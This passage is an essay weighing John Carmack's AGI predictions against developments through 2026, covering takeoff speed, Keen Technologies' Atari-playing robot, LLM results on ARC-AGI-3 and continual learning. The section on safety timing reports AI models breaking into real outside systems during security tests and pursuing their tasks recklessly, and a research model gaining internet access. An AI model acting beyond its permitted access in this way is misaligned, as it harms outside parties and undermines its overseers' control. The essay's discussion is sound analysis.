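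AI that does AI research is a bigger problem for Carmack's argument, because better software gets more out of chips that are already running. If a new method halves the computing each worker needs, the building that runs 76,800 workers can run 153,600 the same day, and some of them could look for the next method. OpenAI already gives its agents research tasks, and they finish a growing share unaided. Carmack's own view of AGI strengthens this worry. If only a handful of insights, each short enough to fit on an envelope, separate the AI of 2022 from a humanlike mind, a few more might separate that mind from a much better one, and rewriting 30,000 lines of code doesn't take long.

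Carmack's best answer is that researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas with experiments. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and an AGI that learns from a lifetime of experience might be especially slow to test. So the speed of a takeoff depends on how much an artificial researcher can learn from small, quick experiments, which nobody knows. The hardware argument makes an overnight takeoff very unlikely, but it is much weaker against one that takes six months.

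### Should safety work wait for the toddler?

Carmack said in 2022 that work on AI safety was premature and that he wouldn't put his own money into it. He thought people should start talking seriously about safety and ethics when a toddler-level system exists, "but probably not before then", because only then would they "know the shape of what we're debating". He said "maybe that's true" of the opposing argument that society has to start early because it is slow to reach agreement.

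This advice depends on his view of takeoff. If the step from toddler to superhuman researcher takes ten years, waiting does little harm. If it takes one year, safety researchers would have only that year to invent their methods, test them and persuade governments and companies to adopt them. Starting too early wastes some money, a much smaller mistake than starting too late.

Waiting also assumes that systems below the threshold can't do serious harm, which events in 2026 have made hard to defend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence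 that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

Neither case required a machine that learns like a child. The damage a system can do depends on its skills and on what its operators connect it to. An AI that hacks at an expert level but has no long-term memory would fall short of Carmack's threshold and still be far more dangerous than a toddler. Carmack did see one risk from early systems. He told Fridman that people might become too emotionally invested in "proto AIs".

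The incidents lend some support to Carmack's preference for studying real systems over imagined ones. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, measures it introduced after an actual failure. But it needed them before anyone had announced a toddler-level AI.

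## What have Keen Technologies and the wider field shown since 2022?

Keen's main published result is a robot that learns to play an Atari game in under six hours. The robot is a good research tool, but its abilities are nothing like a toddler's. The bigger advances came from large language models (LLMs), which Carmack deliberately left to others. By late 2026, LLMs could work out unfamiliar games and do part of a remote employee's job, but they still did not keep learning after training.

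### From television to Atari

Carmack described Keen's research in May 2025 at Upper Bound, Amii's annual conference in Edmonton. Keen then had six researchers, including Sutton. In Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, Carmack wrote that he had first wanted to build an endless "video wall" of TV and games for an AI to explore out of curiosity. This was close to his toddler with a favourite show and a favourite game. He put the video aside because playing several simple games was already hard enough.

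Programs now match or beat the best reported human scores on most Atari games, but only after an enormous amount of practice. The standard amount is 200 million frames at 60 frames a second:

200,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 39 days

of play without a break. Carmack compared this with a graduate student, who can pick up a game in an hour or so. He conceded that a baby who learned to play within a month of first opening its eyes would be rather impressive.

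He also objected to how researchers run these games. In a normal simulation, the game pauses until the program chooses its move, then shows the result immediately. "Reality is not a turn based game", he wrote. Keen built the robot to find out which learning methods still work when the game keeps running while the program chooses.

### How the robot plays

The 2025 version used an Atari 2600+, a modern console that runs the old games through an emulator. A camera filmed the screen, three small motors moved a joystick, and a gaming laptop ran the learning program. The hardest part was reading the score, which the program needs as its reward. Carmack dropped some games because the score moved around on screen or disappeared.

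Keen solved this by replacing the console with a Raspberry Pi computer that runs the games and displays square tags beside the picture to encode the reward and mark the corners of the screen. *Physical Atari* (2026), by Javed, Modayil and colleagues including Sutton and Carmack, describes the finished system and puts the cost of building one at under $1,000. The team also released the code and assembly instructions, as Carmack had promised in 2025.

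The camera takes 30 pictures a second. Software straightens each one, shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels and blends it with the previous ones. A neural network then estimates how much reward each of the 18 joystick actions will lead to. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but one time in 64 it picks at random in case another is better. It chooses a new action 15 times a second and keeps learning as it plays.

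To improve its estimates, the program compares them with what actually happened over the next 12 pictures:

target = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + … + 0.99¹¹ r₁₂ + 0.99¹² V

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the rewards that arrived, and V is the network's estimate of all later rewards. Each reward counts for 1% less for every picture of delay, so a reward one second away is worth 74% of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away only 5%. This works for *Pong* but not for most of what people do. Carmack wants an agent that can carry out a long series of actions with a single reward at the end.

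### Delay and worn-out joysticks

The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a change on the screen, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. In that time, the game advances ten frames, and the robot makes two or three more choices before the first one takes effect.

Many of the best recent methods learn to predict what the screen will show after a given action. They assume that the action takes effect at once, as in a board game. With a delay, the next few frames depend on earlier actions, so the program attributes the result to the wrong action. According to Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for Carmack's talk, the agents that perform best in simulation do poorly under these conditions. Older methods that only estimate rewards do better, though they also play somewhat worse than without a delay, particularly in fast games such as *Breakout*.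 Some of the newer programs are also far too slow to choose an action in real time.

A programmer can recover much of the lost performance by telling the program exactly how long the delay is. Carmack thinks this sidesteps the problem, because a person who picks up a sluggish controller adjusts without being told.

The plastic gears in the robot's first motors wore out, and then the joystick did, because the robot jerked it more violently than people do. Keen fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly switches off a motor when it draws too much current. In *Atlantis*, the joystick sometimes triggered an unintended shot while moving between positions. The program needs a record of its recent actions to interpret these shots.

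After these repairs, Javed and colleagues ran the robot for about 145 hours on six games without anyone having to intervene. It improved at every game, and repeated runs gave similar results. Each run lasted five and a half hours, or roughly 1.2 million frames, 0.6% of the standard amount of practice. But they measured average reward and did not compare the robot with human players, so its progress is hard to judge against Carmack's graduate student.

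Their second experiment is more relevant to continual learning. They trained the program on one robot for six hours, then moved it to another robot built to the same design. It did worse on all six games. In *Pong*, it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When they let it keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, it improved.

This is still a very small step towards a system that learns throughout its life, because the program was adjusting to a slightly different joystick in a game it already knew. Carmack had set a much harder problem in his talk, learning several games one after another and then returning to the first. He wrote that current programs play almost at random when they return to an old game, although they relearn it faster than they first learned it. They also gain little from experience with other games. Learning other games first made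 it harder for DeepMind's Gato to learn a new one.

Carmack suggested a benchmark for this in which a program would play through a set of perhaps eight games three times, spending 400,000 frames on each game every time, for a total of 9.6 million frames, or 44 hours of play. Only the scores from the last cycle would count, so the program would have to remember old games as well as learn new ones quickly. In the published robot experiments, programs trained on each game separately, so the experiments did not address this problem.

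### Did Carmack change his mind about bodies?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Carmack called working in the physical world "an enormous handicap". Three years later he showed an audience a robot, but this probably wasn't a reversal.

His slides introduced the robot as "kind of a stunt" that provided "contact with reality". He encouraged other researchers to add a delay to their simulators, which takes a couple of lines of code, and he still thought that running many copies of an environment at once would be important for training an AGI. Both positions suggest that he had not decided AI needs a body. Keen's experience also supports the original complaint, since a robot can't play faster than real time and Keen spent a good deal of effort on gears and joysticks that a simulator doesn't have.

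Some evidence points the other way. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarised the talk as an argument that researchers can build robust agents "only by confronting the messy challenges of reality". The 2026 paper also recommends learning directly on each robot. But Carmack's notes are more cautious than Amii's summary, and the paper's advice is about robots, not intelligence in general. The simplest explanation is that he wanted a test that researchers couldn't make easier by accident.

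He also used the robot to tease people who expect humanlike robots soon. He wrote that they should ask their "dancing humanoid robot" to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

### What does he think of LLMs?

Carmack called the achievements of LLMs "awe inspiring", but he thinks an LLM can "know everything without learning anything". Developers train LLMs on random samples from a vast mix of text, whereas people and animals learn from one continuous stream of experience. He argued that the mixing is necessary because an LLM trained on a library in order would forget each book while training on the next.

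He wasn't certain that this ruled LLMs out. He asked whether an LLM could carefully learn to do well in an environment that had never appeared in its training. "Even if grotesquely inefficient, that would be an important Bitter Lesson", he wrote. *The Bitter Lesson* is a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that general methods using more computing power keep beating methods built on human expertise. Carmack was therefore admitting that his own approach might lose to LLMs in this way.

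### Any new dates?

There is no confirmed new percentage from Carmack for 2024, 2025 or 2026. Dallas Innovates' *AGI and De-Extinction* (2025) announced that he would discuss AGI at the Venture Dallas conference on 30 October 2025, but gave no forecast. That November, *D Magazine* published a conversation with him under the headline *John Carmack Predicts AI Won't Change the World as Much as People Think*, which is about AI's effects, not its arrival. In an April 2025 post included in Willison's *4 posts tagged "john-carmack"*, Carmack expected AI tools to help small teams make more ambitious games, but gave no date for AGI.

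One second-hand source, a profile of Carmack on the GitHub site of a user called cwejman, attributes "roughly 60% chance of AGI by 2030, 95% by 2050" to the November 2025 coverage. The profile also uses the February 2023 interview, which gave exactly these figures, so the November 2025 attribution may be a mix-up.

If Carmack did repeat them, he had become more optimistic. Only about 5.2 years remained before the end of 2030, and a 60% chance over that period requires

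1 − 0.40^(1/5.2) ≈ 16% a year,

compared with 11% in early 2023. Someone who had kept to 11% would have dropped to about 45% by then. His notes from that May don't read like the work of a man who had just become more confident. On the hardest Atari games, he wrote, programs were still "orders of magnitude" less efficient than people, and "it isn't clear we are on the right track".

### Sutton leaves

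Sutton announced on 13 July 2026 that he and Khurram Javed were leaving Keen to start a company called Oak Lab. They were two of the six researchers Keen had listed a year earlier. Javed had designed the robot's joystick mechanism and was the first author of the paper about it. The paper was due to appear at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026, according to Javed and colleagues.

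The split seems to have been friendly. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton praised Carmack and said he wanted to follow "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wanted "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" instead of more tweaks.

One disagreement was already visible in Carmack's 2025 notes. Many programs store past experience and train on it again later, a technique called replay. Sutton and their colleague Joseph Modayil preferred a program that learns from each moment as it happens and then lets it go. Carmack doubted that such a program could learn varied tasks over several days, and thought that storing everything was practical. He has a point about the storage. At the robot's picture size and speed, a day of experience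 takes up

128 × 128 × 3 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 127 billion bytes,

so a one-terabyte disk would hold about eight days even without compression. The difficulty is learning from it. As Carmack acknowledged, a program that studies old recordings without testing its conclusions can talk itself into a "coherent fantasy".

*AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) also reported that Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns continually on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts, so the 2,500 H100s needed to hold a brain-sized network can draw 1.75 megawatts. If 128 AIs share the chips, each uses about 14 kilowatts, nearly 700 times Oak Lab's target.

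Sutton's departure makes Keen's own goal of a prototype by 2030 harder to reach. It matters much less for Carmack's percentage, which was about anyone in the world succeeding, and two small labs trying different ideas might even have a better chance than one. Sutton's comments on the state of the field are a bigger problem for the percentage, because if AI needs a thorough reworking, a few simple insights with clear antecedents in old papers may not be enough. Carmack has had similar doubts, asking on one of his slides whether neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way of training them, are "even the right thing".

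### Can the AI of 2026 learn an unfamiliar game?

The result that Carmack said would be important arrived within about eighteen months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Players must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win, and the scoring accounts for how many actions people need. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1%.

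By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz also reported 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 30-point gap between Astra's scores shows that the software around a model still greatly affects its performance, but either score is a large advance in eight months.

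It also weakens Carmack's old objection about Gato's hand-written rewards, because an ARC-AGI-3 player receives no list of rewards for each unfamiliar game and has to find out what counts as winning.

But the games wait for each move, so they don't test what Keen's robot tests. The models also learn differently from the robot. Their parameters stay fixed while they play, and they keep what they discover in their context, the text and images they are currently working with. Once that context is gone, the discoveries are lost unless the surrounding software has saved notes.

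### Can it do a remote worker's job?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff give to AI agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The results varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

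This is well short of Carmack's universal remote worker. Someone hired for a day would face about three such tasks, and if success on each were independent, the agent would get through all three unaided only

0.46³ ≈ 10%

of the time. These were also tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to delegate, in a field its models know well. Still, an employer who is willing to check the work can already get a lot out of a worker like this, and the success rate doubled in seven months.

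LLMs are getting closer to doing a worker's job without first going through the toddler-like stage that Carmack expected. If they become able to do that job, his threshold will have been a poor guide to when AI changes the economy, regardless of how his 55–60% estimate holds up.

### Does it keep learning, and do people think it is conscious?

Current systems fall shortest at continual learning. Constantin contrasted Oak Lab's plan with "a data centre full of frozen models", which was a fair description of the industry in July 2026. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by Sequoia Capital, one of Keen's investors, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that restarts a few of a network's least useful units at a time. But Sutton and colleagues designed the algorithm mainly for a different problem, in which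 a network that has trained for a long time loses the ability to learn anything new, and solving that problem doesn't guarantee that the network will remember what it learned earlier.

Saved notes are a partial substitute. An agent that writes down what it discovers and reads it the next day has, in some sense, learned from experience. Carmack can't object to the storage this requires, since he was willing to keep terabytes. Notes work well for facts, such as where a company keeps its files, but badly for skills such as timing a shot in *Pong*, which the robot could only recover by practising.

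Carmack's stricter 2023 wording also required most people to recognise the system as conscious. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 838 Americans and 582 AI researchers in 2024. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by the end of 2024, and 30% by 2034. The median researcher gave 1% and 25%. The survey predates the 2026 models, but opinion would have had to change extremely fast for most people to consider those models conscious now.

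### Have signs of life already appeared?

Some people think AI has passed much higher thresholds than Carmack's. In June, *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had told Joe Rogan that AGI had arrived about three months earlier. Others expect a long wait. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy put AGI a decade away and that Sutton had called LLMs a "dead end". Sutton has since told Sequoia that LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Andreessen has a financial interest in AI companies, and Karpathy made his estimate before the jump on ARC-AGI-3. All three were also talking about full AGI or intelligence in general, so their views don't settle whether AI has reached Carmack's toddler-level threshold.

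The case that signs of life have appeared by another route, in LLM agents, is stronger than it was a year ago. Children work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by trying things, so an agent that does the same can reasonably be counted as showing the human-like learning Carmack asked for. LLM agents also respond to education and engineering, and it would be odd to disqualify them because they were first trained on text.

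But Carmack built his company around continual learning. Unlike a toddler, an LLM has no memory of a puzzle it solved the day before, except for any notes it saved. It also has no favourite game that it returns to because it likes it, which was his complaint about Gato. By his standard, the models of late 2026 have not reached the threshold, though much less is missing than in 2022, and Keen has been working on what remains.
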